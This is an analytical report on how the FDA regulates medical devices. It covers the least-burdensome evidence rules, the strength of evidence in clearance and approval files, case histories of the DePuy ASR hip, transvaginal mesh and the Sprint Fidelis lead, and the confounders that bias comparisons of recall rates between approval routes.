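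The biggest gap is that the FDA had no reliable counts from before 2001, four years after the first law. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult even with such counts, because the agency was already reducing its demands for some devices. Its 1999 draft gives the example of metal stents that hold open a bile duct blocked by cancer. In the 1980s the FDA wanted clinical data on these stents, but after the first ten or so submissions it found that bench tests tracked the results in patients well, and it largely stopped asking for clinical data.

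The FDA's requirements for replacement heart valves changed in a similar way. From 1976, makers had to test a new valve in a trial against one already on the market. In 1994 the FDA began to accept trials without a comparison group if they met benchmarks drawn from ten years of published results on 10,000 patients. A new valve needed 800 valve-years of follow-up, enough to rule out the rarest of the main complications occurring at twice its benchmark rate. Both changes came before the least-burdensome laws and had a decent scientific basis, so the FDA would presumably have accepted some of the lighter evidence it allowed after 1997 even without those laws.

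Review times don't settle the matter either. *Least Burdensome* (Zalewski, Griffin and Woollett, 2025), a law-journal article that favors the rule, gives FDA figures showing that the average PMA decision took 350 days for fiscal 2013 and 272 for fiscal 2018. The average for 510(k)s, the more common route, hardly changed, from 124 days to 123. These totals include the makers' time as well as the FDA's, so they don't cleanly measure what the FDA asked for.

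### A rule that nobody measured

In 2002 the FDA wrote that it was developing tools to check whether staff followed the least-burdensome principles. Fifteen years later GAO found that the agency had no performance measure for this. The two checklists it had produced were for a type of meeting it now rarely holds. Officials said the principle was too general to measure easily.

Training on the least-burdensome provisions had lapsed too. The FDA told GAO that it ran dedicated courses from 1997 through 1999, but it had no record of what they taught. After that, reviewers mostly heard the provisions mentioned briefly in other courses. One course for new staff included a slide that named the provisions without explaining them.

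The Cures Act forced some changes. By the time of the FDA's *Least Burdensome Training Audit*, a 2018 report to Congress, all 1,415 device reviewers and supervisors had taken the new training. Average scores on a five-question test rose from 71.5 to 91.4 percent at the device center. Opinions about what happened back at work were further apart:

- Among reviewers and supervisors at the device center, 75 percent said they always applied the least-burdensome principles. Supervisors judging their own teams put "always" at 41 percent.
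- Of 224 industry respondents, none said that the FDA always requested the minimum needed for a decision. About 31 percent said it did so frequently, and 49 percent occasionally.
- Asked about the number of problems their teams raised with makers, 38 percent of supervisors said it had decreased, 53 percent saw no change and 9 percent saw an increase.

The industry survey is weak evidence because trade representatives collected the answers, about two months after the training began. The supervisors' answers are a little more informative and suggest a modest drop in requests, though the FDA acknowledged that it lacked the data to confirm it. None of the reported questions covered whether a reviewer had ever left out a request that a patient might have wanted the reviewer to make.

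### Does the rule work in only one direction?

That omission suggests a structural argument against the least-burdensome provisions. An applicant who is asked for too much evidence knows at once and can object, but when a reviewer asks for too little, the applicant is pleased and the patients who might have objected never hear of it. A process that corrects only the first kind of mistake should lead reviewers to ask for less evidence over thousands of reviews, even if they initially make both kinds equally often.

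Much of the process guards against the FDA asking for too much evidence rather than too little. An applicant can go to the device center's ombudsman, appeal to the reviewer's supervisor or ask for a special dispute panel. When the FDA refuses an application, it must explain how it considered the applicant's burden, but it doesn't have to give a matching explanation when it approves a device on light evidence. Congress required the training audit to include interviews with industry, but not with patients or doctors. Even GAO, in arguing for a performance measure, warned that without one the FDA might be asking for information unnecessarily, but did not raise the possibility that the agency was asking for too little.

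The format of the letters adds to the pressure. Under guidance that the FDA issued in 2000 and updated in 2017, for each request the reviewer identifies the problem, explains why the information already submitted falls short, ties the request to the legal standard and says what would resolve it. The 2017 version adds that a supervisor must check every letter before it goes out. Reviewers also sign a statement that their requests represent the minimum necessary. These practices are sensible and make the letters clearer, but they also make it easier for a reviewer to drop a vague worry than to pursue it, because pursuing it takes a good deal of writing.

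Still, people can challenge a reviewer's request for too little evidence. GAO notes that people outside the FDA, and not only applicants, can seek review of its decisions through petitions and hearings. In practice, though, an outsider would first have to learn what the reviewer did not ask for. Inside the agency, a supervisor can also send a weak file back, and the FDA can always refuse a device if the evidence is thin.

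Applicants do not seem to get their way easily when they appeal. From 2013 through 2016, the FDA sent more than 12,000 letters, and applicants appealed 63 significant decisions. Of those appeals, 33 raised least-burdensome issues. The FDA agreed at least partly with the applicant in 11 of the 33 and upheld its reviewers in the other 22. In one of the 11, a senior official found that some requests had gone too far but that the maker had still not shown equivalence, so the FDA reopened the file and sent new requests.

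Formal appeals were only some of the disputes, however. The ombudsman got involved 360 times in 2016, compared with 3,444 submissions, and officials thought many of those cases were about how much evidence was appropriate. The appeals GAO counted were also of final decisions. None of these figures would include a request that a reviewer dropped because they expected an argument.

Industry sees the opposite bias, toward asking for too much. Its representatives told GAO that reviewers sometimes ask for information out of "intellectual curiosity" and have not always said why they need it. They also said that companies often comply with requests they think are excessive, because an appeal could harm relations with the people who will review their next device. The 11 successful appeals show that some requests were excessive. An outside assessment in 2014 found that reviewers had no clear threshold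 for sending a letter, which would lead to some requests that were too large and, presumably, some that were too small.

Zalewski and colleagues cite a deeper version of industry's complaint, which is that the FDA puts the fear of doing harm ahead of benefit to patients. On this view, the agency scrutinizes every risk, however minor, but treats the death of a patient waiting for treatment as an "Act of God." If so, reviewers already tend to ask for too much, and a procedure that can only reduce what they request could bring them closer to the right amount. This is a fair reply, because we know which way the procedure moves reviewers but not where they started or how far they moved. Letter counts don't measure either, so the evidence has to come from the files themselves. The same evidence would be missing under any AI law that limited a regulator's requests without recording what it chose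 not to request.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Congress does not appear to have changed the provisions since 2016. Zalewski and colleagues list only the three laws and treat the 2019 guidance as current. They want the FDA to apply the same principle to drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells). One of them works for a company that makes near-copies of biologics and would gain from lighter requirements, but they report no outside funding for the article and no conflicts of interest.

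Continuing to reduce what it reviews, the FDA announced plans to drop the 510(k) requirement for several more kinds of device, according to *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The 2019 guidance treats such exemptions as an application of the least-burdensome idea. They go well beyond limiting what the FDA asks for, because the maker no longer submits anything for the agency to question. The FDA also plans new guidance on AI and surgical robots, which Taylor (2026) lists among its fiscal 2027 priorities in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

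Staffing and fees may matter as much as the least-burdensome laws. FDA device officials said they were rebuilding their workforce after the 2025 layoffs and were optimistic about the next user-fee agreement, as RAPS reported in *Tarver*. The 2012 agreement coincided with a fall in 510(k) letters from 155 to 88 per 100 submissions in a single year, a bigger change than any in GAO's counts for the years after the 1997 law.

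## The evidence found in clearance and approval files

The FDA's letters show what reviewers asked for, but not what makers finally supplied. To find that out, several groups of researchers have gone through the summaries that the agency publishes when it approves or clears a device. For most outsiders, these summaries are the best available record of why a device reached the market, but they don't contain the whole file, so a study missing from a summary may still exist.

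### Studies behind premarket approvals

Premarket approval is the most demanding route, so its files should hold the strongest evidence. *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval* (Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, 2009) reviewed the summaries for 78 cardiovascular devices approved from 2000 through 2007. Of the 123 studies the makers relied on, 33 (27 percent) assigned patients to treatments at random and 17 (14 percent) used blinding, which hides who received which treatment. For 51 of the devices, the evidence was a single study.

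The 123 studies had 213 primary end points, the main outcomes by which researchers judge success. Only 111 of these were compared with a control group. For 34 of the 111, the controls were retrospective, meaning they were earlier patients. This can make a new device look better than it is if care has improved for other reasons since those patients were treated.

Most of the end points (187, or 88 percent) were also surrogates, which stand in for outcomes such as survival. Kramer and colleagues give the example of judging a heart device by whether doctors successfully implanted its lead, the wire that connects it to the heart. By that measure, a lead that was implanted successfully but broke three years later would still count as a success.

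The analyses also left out some patients. In 122 of 157 cases, Dhruva and colleagues found a mismatch between the number of patients enrolled and the number analyzed. Kramer and colleagues describe a follow-up that examined how the same 123 studies handled "training" patients, the first people on whom a doctor tries a new device. Twenty studies enrolled such patients. All 20 excluded them from the effectiveness results, and 19 also excluded them from the safety results. Leaving them out makes a device look better than it will be when used by a surgeon who is still learning how to use it.

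Kramer and colleagues also reviewed cardiovascular approvals from the same years, and their findings were somewhat more favorable. They checked whether end points were clearly defined and had a set time for measurement. Effectiveness end points met that test in 82 percent of trials and safety end points in 60 percent. The two reviews are compatible, because a surrogate end point can be clearly defined.

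It would be unfair to hold every device to the standard of a drug trial, because some, such as mechanical heart pumps, can't be hidden from the patient. Two FDA officials argued in 2017 that practical limits often rule out the blinded, randomized trials usual for drugs (Brennan, 2017, *FDA Offers its Views on Medical Device Trials*). These limits justify a lack of blinding better than a lack of control groups, since doctors can randomly assign patients to one of two stents without hiding anything.

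Randomized trials appear only slightly more common in later files. Among 165 pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval) for new cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved from 2005 through 2020, 36 percent were randomized, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*. That count leaves out minor studies, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 27 percent.

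Some of the evidence may look weak only because the FDA's summaries omit study details. Science 2.0's *FDA approving medical devices without sound evidence* reported that Dhruva and colleagues conceded this possibility but argued that the summaries ought to be thorough. Doctors often have no other source for this information. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites estimates that between 20 and 51 percent of the premarket studies of high-risk cardiovascular devices remained unpublished.

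These reviews can't show how the least-burdensome provisions affected the strength of evidence. Every device in Dhruva and colleagues' sample was approved after the 1997 law, so there is no earlier group to compare it with, and studies from before the law might have been just as weak.

### Changes to approved devices

Manufacturers file a PMA supplement to change an approved device. Some supplements need a clinical study, while others need only laboratory tests. The most demanding kind, the panel-track supplement, covers significant changes to a device or its use and always requires clinical data. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg, 2017) examined the studies behind 78 panel-track supplements that the FDA approved between April 2006 and October 2015. The table compares its results with those of Dhruva and colleagues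 for original approvals.

| | Original approvals, heart devices, 2000–2007 | Panel-track supplements, all high-risk devices, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 78 | 78 |
| Supporting studies | 123 | 83 |
| Applications with a single study | 65% | 91% |
| Randomized studies | 27% | 45% |
| Blinded studies | 14% | 30% |
| Primary end points compared with controls | 52% | 38% |
| Surrogate end points | 88% | 81% |

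The supplement studies were more often randomized, but each was also more often the only study supporting its approval. The median study enrolled 185 patients and followed them for 180 days, which is short for an implant that a patient may carry for decades. The FDA required a further study after approval for 29 of the 78 supplements. Of the 83 studies, 33 did not report some patients' ages, so doctors could not be sure whether the results applied to the elderly.

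Most changes go through lighter kinds of supplement. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices via original and supplement premarket approval pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices from 1979 through 2012. The FDA also approved 5,829 supplements, a median of 50 per original approval, and 37 percent of them changed the device's design. Of 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 of a type that often involves significant design changes, only 15 (23 percent) included new clinical data.

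Running a trial for each of 50 changes would be absurd if most of them are as small as a new battery supplier. Rome and colleagues warned against concluding that the FDA was failing to review supplements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data*. But 50 small changes can add up to a large one, the same drift that theory predicts for chains of 510(k)s, so a doctor who implants the latest model may be relying on a trial of a substantially different design.

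Supplements predate the 1997 law. Rome and colleagues found that the FDA approved an average of about 2.6 per device per year, excluding those for manufacturing changes, and that this rate was stable over the whole period.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 devices approved from 2008 through 2019, with 10,766 supplements between them, and found that more supplements went with more recalls. The supplements may have introduced faults, but complicated devices probably need more changes and break more often, and a maker may file a supplement to fix a fault. The quality of the original study isn't a reliable guide to recalls. Mooghali and colleagues compared 193 high-risk devices and found that most features of the devices and their premarket studies had no significant association with recalls, as RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket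 evaluation for identifying recalls* reported. Recalls are a crude measure of harm, so this finding doesn't make good trials pointless, but it is a reason not to assume that every device approved on a small or uncontrolled study will be recalled.

### Public evidence for implants cleared by 510(k)

*Lack of publicly available scientific evidence on the safety and effectiveness* (Zuckerman, Brown and Das, 2014) reports that about 400 implants a year reach the US market through the 510(k), compared with fewer than 20 through premarket approval, the stricter route.

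Researchers took 50 implants that the FDA had cleared over five years, including cardiovascular, dental, neurological and orthopedic devices, and searched the agency's public database for scientific evidence of substantial equivalence. A 1990 law requires such evidence to be public, but they found it for 8 of the 50. The implants had 1,105 listed predicates, and evidence was available for 31 of those, about 3 percent. Heneghan, an Oxford researcher who summarized the study, noted that most of the evidence was not clinical.

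The study measures only what was disclosed, so it may miss bench tests that a maker gave the FDA but left out of the public summary. Zuckerman acknowledged this possibility in the National Center for Health Research's *Medical Devices Lack Safety Evidence, Study Finds*, saying that if wonderful studies existed, "there's no way for the public to see it." The lack of disclosure still matters more for a 510(k) than for a PMA, because the case for a new implant rests on its predicate, and a surgeon who wants to know how good the predicate was will nearly always find no public evidence.

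### Heart devices that makers later recalled

See and colleagues (2024), in *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices Between 2013 and 2022*, worked backward from failures. They identified 137 Class I recalls, the most serious kind, which affected 157 different cardiovascular devices, and then checked the FDA's summaries for clinical testing before sale. Thirty of the 157 devices (19 percent) had any. The share varied greatly by route:

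- 7 of 112 devices cleared by 510(k), or 6 percent
- 6 of 25 approved through a PMA supplement, or 24 percent
- 17 of 20 approved through an original PMA, or 85 percent

The median recall affected 7,649 units, and 42 of the devices had more than one Class I recall. Follow-up after sale was also limited. The FDA required postmarket studies for 22 of the 45 PMA devices, and 14 of those studies ran late. It had not ordered postmarket surveillance for any of the 112 devices cleared by 510(k).

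See and colleagues had no comparison group of devices that stayed on the market, so the 6 percent figure doesn't show that recalled devices were tested less than others. Most 510(k)s involve no clinical data, and the rate of clinical testing may have been the same among cleared heart devices that weren't recalled. The 17 original PMA devices were recalled even though they had been tested. Device design, the most common cause of recall and the one a study before sale is most likely to expose, accounted for 31 percent of the recalls.

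In an editorial on the study, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued for treating devices more like drugs. He pointed out that the FDA would never excuse a new statin from trials because it resembles an older one, but usually excuses new devices on those grounds. Healio reported his argument in *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices subject to class I recall* (2024). His comparison is strongest for permanent implants, because a patient can't stop using a faulty implant as easily as they could stop taking a drug.

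The histories of a hip implant, a surgical mesh and a heart lead help explain how thin evidence leads to injured patients, which counts of studies do not. Researchers studied these products because they failed, so these cases cannot show how often devices fail.

### The DePuy ASR hip

The ASR XL was a hip replacement in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace the implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices.

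Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III and would ordinarily have needed premarket approval. But the law let high-risk types that predated 1976 keep using the 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for completing this work, but 19 types were still unresolved at the end of 2012. The ASR got the lighter review because of this backlog, not because anyone had judged it a moderate risk.

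Three features mattered in the application: a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal-on-metal joint, and unusually large balls (57 to 63 millimeters across). No earlier hip combined all three, so DePuy compared each feature with different predicates. Most predicates for the porous surface were not metal-on-metal. Some predicates for the large balls were partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's own cartilage instead of a metal cup.

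The metal-on-metal joint traced back to three hips from before 1976: the McKee–Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because their patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. One metal-on-metal hip, the Metasul, did have good clinical support, but its balls were no larger than 32 millimeters and its cup had a layer of plastic behind the metal lining.

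Comparing devices this way can't detect problems that come from combining their features. Even if a large ball works well against cartilage and a small metal ball works well in a metal cup, a large metal ball in a metal cup may not be safe. A study of patients would have tested the whole hip, but the FDA never required one. The single-predicate rule in the FDA's 2014 guidance would probably have made DePuy's argument harder to make.

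The failure showed up abroad, in national registries that record joint replacements and repeat operations. In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, the Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery. Between nine months and a year after the operation, patients with the ASR needed repeat surgery at 2.6 times the rate of patients with conventional hips, and the gap later widened. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of ASR hips needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand," and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

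Ardaugh and colleagues write that thousands of Americans were affected, but give no exact count. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study the products they had already sold.

Ardaugh and colleagues think that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before sale, but that would have depended on the trial's size and length. Suppose a trial had 185 patients, the median in Zheng and colleagues' sample, divided equally between the ASR and an ordinary hip. If 1 percent of ordinary hips and 2.6 percent of ASR hips needed repeat surgery in the first year, there would be about one repeat operation in the ordinary group and two or three in the ASR group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over five years, at roughly the rates in England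 and Wales, there would be about 3 in the ordinary group and 12 in the ASR group. A trial long enough to show the problem would have kept the hip off the market for years, while a short one would have been falsely reassuring.

### Transvaginal mesh

Surgeons use synthetic mesh to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place, a condition called prolapse. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) uses FDA records to trace the clearance of 61 devices back to two products. One was the ProteGen Sling, which the FDA cleared in 1996 and which later left the market. The other was Mersilene, a mesh that surgeons had used to repair hernias since 1954.

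*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* reports that the ProteGen had cited Mersilene as its predicate, although Mersilene was a hernia mesh, made for the abdominal wall, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. In its 1999 guidance on mesh, the FDA asked makers how much pulling and pressure their material could take before it tore, but did not ask for fatigue tests, which would show how the material held up under repeated strain. Researchers knew little about the mechanics of the pelvic floor at the time, so it would have been hard to say what counted as a good result.

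Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. For the products they could match to a published randomized trial, the first trial appeared a median of 5 years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the 11 meshes with the most descendants, more than 100 each. The FDA's website had no summary for six of them and no clinical data for any.

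Reports of injuries from vaginal mesh accumulated in an FDA database, and the agency issued a public warning in October 2008, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. In 2011 it warned again, this time saying that serious complications were not rare. They included mesh wearing through the wall of the vagina, infection, and punctured organs. Trials came later, and a Cochrane review of 37 of them concluded that permanent mesh may make prolapse less likely to return but leads to more repeat surgery and more bladder damage.

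In 2012 the FDA issued 119 orders for safety studies, covering 126 devices from 34 companies. Five years later, this was the result:

| What happened | Orders |
|---|---|
| Maker stopped selling the device | 79 |
| Maker changed the device's approved use, so the order no longer applied | 26 |
| Maker had gone out of business | 2 |
| Device turned out not to be a vaginal mesh | 1 |
| Maker was carrying out a study | 11 |

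Because some makers combined their orders, the last row represents seven studies, only one of them a randomized trial, with 2,756 participants in total. None had reported results. Withdrawing a device protects future patients and may be the right outcome for a poor product, but it leaves the women who already have the mesh with no better idea of their own risk. An order to gather evidence after sale is a weak substitute for evidence before sale if the maker can avoid the order by leaving the market.

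The number of women affected is uncertain. Heneghan and colleagues counted devices, not patients. US surgeons performed an estimated 300,000 prolapse operations a year, but only some involved mesh, and a registry to follow such patients did not begin until 2016. In January 2016 the FDA moved transvaginal mesh for prolapse to Class III, and in April 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it, as The BMJ reported.

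Heneghan and colleagues say the evidence suggests that mid-urethral slings, which belong to the same family of products and use similar mesh to treat incontinence, are safe and effective. The comparison with an earlier device did not distinguish this use of mesh from the one that failed.

### The Sprint Fidelis lead

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a lead, a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart. It reached the market through a supplement to an existing premarket approval, not through a 510(k). The FDA had granted that approval in December 1993 for an older product, the Transvene. Through a series of supplements, Medtronic won approval for thinner and thinner leads, including the Sprint Quattro and, in June 2004, the Fidelis. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this history in a 2010 ruling on patients' lawsuits.

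The FDA accepted bench tests of the defibrillator lead without any data from patients, according to *Semper Fidelis*, by the cardiologist William Maisel. Doctors liked the lead because it was thin and easy to implant, and over the next three years they used it with 90 percent of Medtronic's defibrillators.

Doctors at a Minneapolis heart center then noticed more broken Fidelis leads than they expected. A broken lead can make a defibrillator shock a patient for no reason, or keep it from delivering a shock when the patient's heart stops. In *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead*, Hauser and colleagues (2007) compared 583 Fidelis leads from their practice with the older Quattro and searched the FDA's injury reports for similar cases. Medtronic stopped selling the Fidelis in October 2007, and the FDA designated the action a Class I recall,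 listing the cause as "Device Design".

By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads, 172,000 of them in the United States, according to the FDA. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), a letter to doctors, reported 665 confirmed fractures and five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009) put the number of deaths at 13, four of them connected with operations to remove a lead. Because removal is dangerous, Medtronic advised most patients to keep a lead that still worked. Reuters Health reported that about 100,000 people still had one of the leads in early 2011.

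Even if the FDA had demanded a clinical trial, an ordinary one would probably have missed the defect. In Medtronic's follow-up study, 97.7 percent of Fidelis leads were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1 percent of Quattro leads, and the difference was not statistically significant. A trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group and 30 months of follow-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small. The cardiovascular studies that Dhruva and colleagues reviewed had 308 patients on average. A bench test that reproduced the bending of a lead inside a beating heart, or close monitoring of the first few thousand patients, might have done more good than a small trial.

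The Quattro also reached patients through a supplement to the Transvene approval, but it proved reliable, and doctors compared the Fidelis against it. Neither lead's record is enough on its own to judge whether supplements are reckless or work well. Researchers did run a clinical study of a later thin lead. *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study* describes the study's design and cites the recalls of the Fidelis and of another thin lead, the Riata.

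### The proposal to replace the 510(k)

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an outside body that advises the government on health, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. The institute published its answer in July 2011 in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*.

The committee concluded that the 510(k) is generally not meant to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that no adjustment could make it do so while the test remained equivalence to an earlier device. Its reasoning was mostly legal and historical. The chains of predicates began with devices from before 1976 that nobody had systematically assessed individually, and new technology rarely prevented a finding of equivalence. About 15 percent of the Class II and III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found 99.5 percent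 of those equivalent.

The committee complained that the data on devices already in use were too poor to show whether those devices were safe. It did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it did not suggest that any particular cleared device was dangerous. It wrote that long use in practice gives at least some confidence in the older devices. It also could not say whether the 510(k) helped or hindered innovation.

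In its report, the Institute of Medicine proposed that Congress replace the 510(k) for Class II devices with a system that combined review before sale with monitoring afterward and provided reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness throughout a device's life. Comparison with other devices could still be part of the evidence. But the Institute also said that nobody yet had enough information to design such a system, so the FDA should collect it first. It recommended no repairs to the 510(k) in the meantime because it considered them a poor use of scarce money. The report was easy to set aside because the Institute was asking Congress to give up a working process for one that did not exist.

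The FDA rejected the main recommendation almost at once. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device center, said that the 510(k) "should not be eliminated" but that the agency was open to other proposals, and that many of the findings matched changes already under way, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The agency added that the recommendations were not binding and that a new system might need an act of Congress, according to Endovascular Today's *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of FDA's 510(k) Process*. AdvaMed, the main trade group for device makers, praised parts of the report but strongly disagreed with abandoning the 510(k), according to Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*.

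Congress and the FDA have since made narrower changes. A 2012 law let the FDA move a type of device to another class by issuing an order, which is quicker than writing a regulation. The change was meant to help clear the backlog that had let the ASR onto the market. The agency tightened the rules on combining predicates in its 2014 guidance, and in 2016 it moved mesh for prolapse to Class III.

The 2012 law did less about the rule that lets a voluntarily recalled device serve as a predicate. Shuren and some members of Congress had called for closing that gap, but the law did so less directly than some of them wanted, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

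## Recall rates and what they say about weaker evidence

The FDA's recall database covers thousands of devices, and several research groups have used it to look for a link between how a device reached the market and whether it was later recalled.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen reported in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011) that 71 percent of the most serious recalls from 2005 through 2009 involved 510(k) devices, which is the best-known figure from this work. The share was almost the same among the recalled heart devices that See and colleagues studied. These shares alone don't show that the 510(k) lets through more dangerous devices than premarket approval does.

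### The missing denominator

A pathway's share of recalls means little without its share of devices. Suppose the FDA lets 10,000 devices onto the market, 9,900 through 510(k) and 100 through premarket approval (PMA), and 100 of the 10,000 later have serious recalls. If 71 of the recalled devices came through 510(k), that pathway accounts for most of the recalls, but only 0.7 percent of its devices had a serious recall, compared with 29 percent of PMA devices.

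That example is imaginary, but real recall data show the same pattern. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers the 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared by 510(k) from 2008 through 2017 and the 310 that it approved through original PMA applications. By the end of 2019, the 510(k) devices accounted for 97 percent of the recalls, but they also made up 99 percent of the devices. Makers had recalled 10.7 percent of the 510(k) devices and 27.1 percent of the PMA devices at least once. For Class I recalls, the shares were 0.8 percent and 5.2 percent.

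Devices that have been on sale longer have had more time to go wrong. According to Citeline's *'Paradoxical' FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality*, an FDA review of ten years of recalls found that devices more than five years old had more recalls than younger devices. Dubin and colleagues therefore used a hazard ratio, which is how many times higher the rate of an event is in one group than in another over the same period. PMA devices had 2.74 times the hazard of any recall and 7.30 times the hazard of a Class I recall. The second ratio is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 to 12, because only 16 PMA devices had a Class I recall.

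Earlier studies had found the opposite. In one, 510(k) devices had 11.5 times the recall risk of PMA devices, and in another they had twice the risk of a serious recall. Dubin and colleagues suspect that both studies counted every PMA supplement as a separate device. The second study included nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years, and about 27 of them (0.45 percent) had a Class I recall. If those 27 recalls were divided by some 300 original approvals instead, the rate would be about 9 percent.

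The reasoning behind the 71 percent figure is still used. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) discusses whether less rigorous routes lead to more problems and cites the finding that most recalls involved 510(k) devices, but does not mention that nearly all devices take the 510(k) route.

### Why the stricter route has more recalls

The hazard ratio of 2.74 more likely arose because the two groups differ in many ways besides testing than because demanding more evidence makes devices worse.

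The FDA sends the riskiest devices to premarket approval, so devices approved that way can fail more often even if the test is better. This is confounding by risk, because a device's danger affects both how much testing it gets and how often it fails.

Dubin and colleagues' model allows for differences between medical specialties, but each specialty is broad. Cardiology, for example, includes both replacement heart valves and electrocardiographs. The table shows the share of devices in selected specialties that makers had recalled by the end of 2019, calculated from Dubin and colleagues' counts.

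| Specialty | 510(k) devices recalled | PMA devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 474 of 3,785 (13%) | 38 of 115 (33%) |
| Microbiology | 81 of 718 (11%) | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| Pathology | 14 of 80 (18%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Ophthalmology | 67 of 656 (10%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Orthopedics | 578 of 5,375 (11%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| All specialties | 3,012 of 28,246 (11%) | 84 of 310 (27%) |

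Orthopedic devices show the opposite pattern, but only 24 of them are PMA devices, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Heart devices make up 37 percent of the PMA group and 13 percent of the 510(k) group, and they account for 11 of the 16 PMA devices with a Class I recall.

Surveillance also confounds the comparison of recall rates, because PMA devices get more attention after sale. The FDA orders follow-up studies for them more often, and regular checks on patients turn up faults that would otherwise go unreported. Suppose 20 percent of the devices on each route have a fault that deserves a recall, and people discover 90 percent of the faults in PMA devices but only 40 percent of those in 510(k) devices. Makers would then recall 18 percent of the PMA devices and 8 percent of the 510(k) devices, although the two groups were equally faulty.

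Injury reports are incomplete enough to make a gap like that possible. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, because the FDA had allowed some companies to submit "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. That total alone doesn't show which route the missing reports belong to, so adding them could widen or narrow the gap between the routes.

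Some harm never leads to a recall. Dubin and colleagues give the example of Essure, a permanent birth-control implant that Bayer took off the market without a formal recall. Recall severity grades can also mislead. The DePuy ASR hip recall was only Class II, while a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year had a Class I recall but did much less damage to public health.

The remaining difference is in how the FDA counts devices. When a maker significantly changes a 510(k) device, it needs a new clearance, which adds a device to the database. When it changes a PMA device, it files a supplement instead, and any resulting recall goes on the record of the original approval. The recall of the Sprint Fidelis leads, which were breaking, therefore counts against the Transvene approval of 1993.

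Counting each version of a product as a separate device could greatly change the recall rate. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, a later study from the same group, counted 1,635 design changes to 373 PMA devices, or about four each, so a typical device has gone through about five versions. Suppose each version has a 6 percent chance of being recalled for a fault of its own. The five versions would count as five devices with a 6 percent recall rate on the 510(k) route, but as one device with a 27 percent chance of at least one recall under a single PMA.

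The example overstates the effect, because many design changes are too small to need a new 510(k), and a fault in all five versions would put all five clearances on the recall list. Even so, this way of counting probably accounts for a good part of the 2.74.

Comparing the two routes therefore can't show whether testing helps or does harm. For that, we would need to know how pacemakers would have turned out if the FDA had cleared them on bench tests alone. The 510(k)'s 97 percent share can still help a hospital decide where to look for recalled products, for example. It should look mostly among its 510(k) devices, because 3,012 of the 3,096 recalled devices were on that route.

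### One route, many kinds of device

Comparing devices on the same route removes some of these problems, because they face the same legal test and the FDA counts them in the same way. Recall rates still differ widely, however. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared from 2008 through 2023. Makers had recalled 6.2 percent of them, compared with 11.4 percent of the 45,182 other 510(k) devices from those years.

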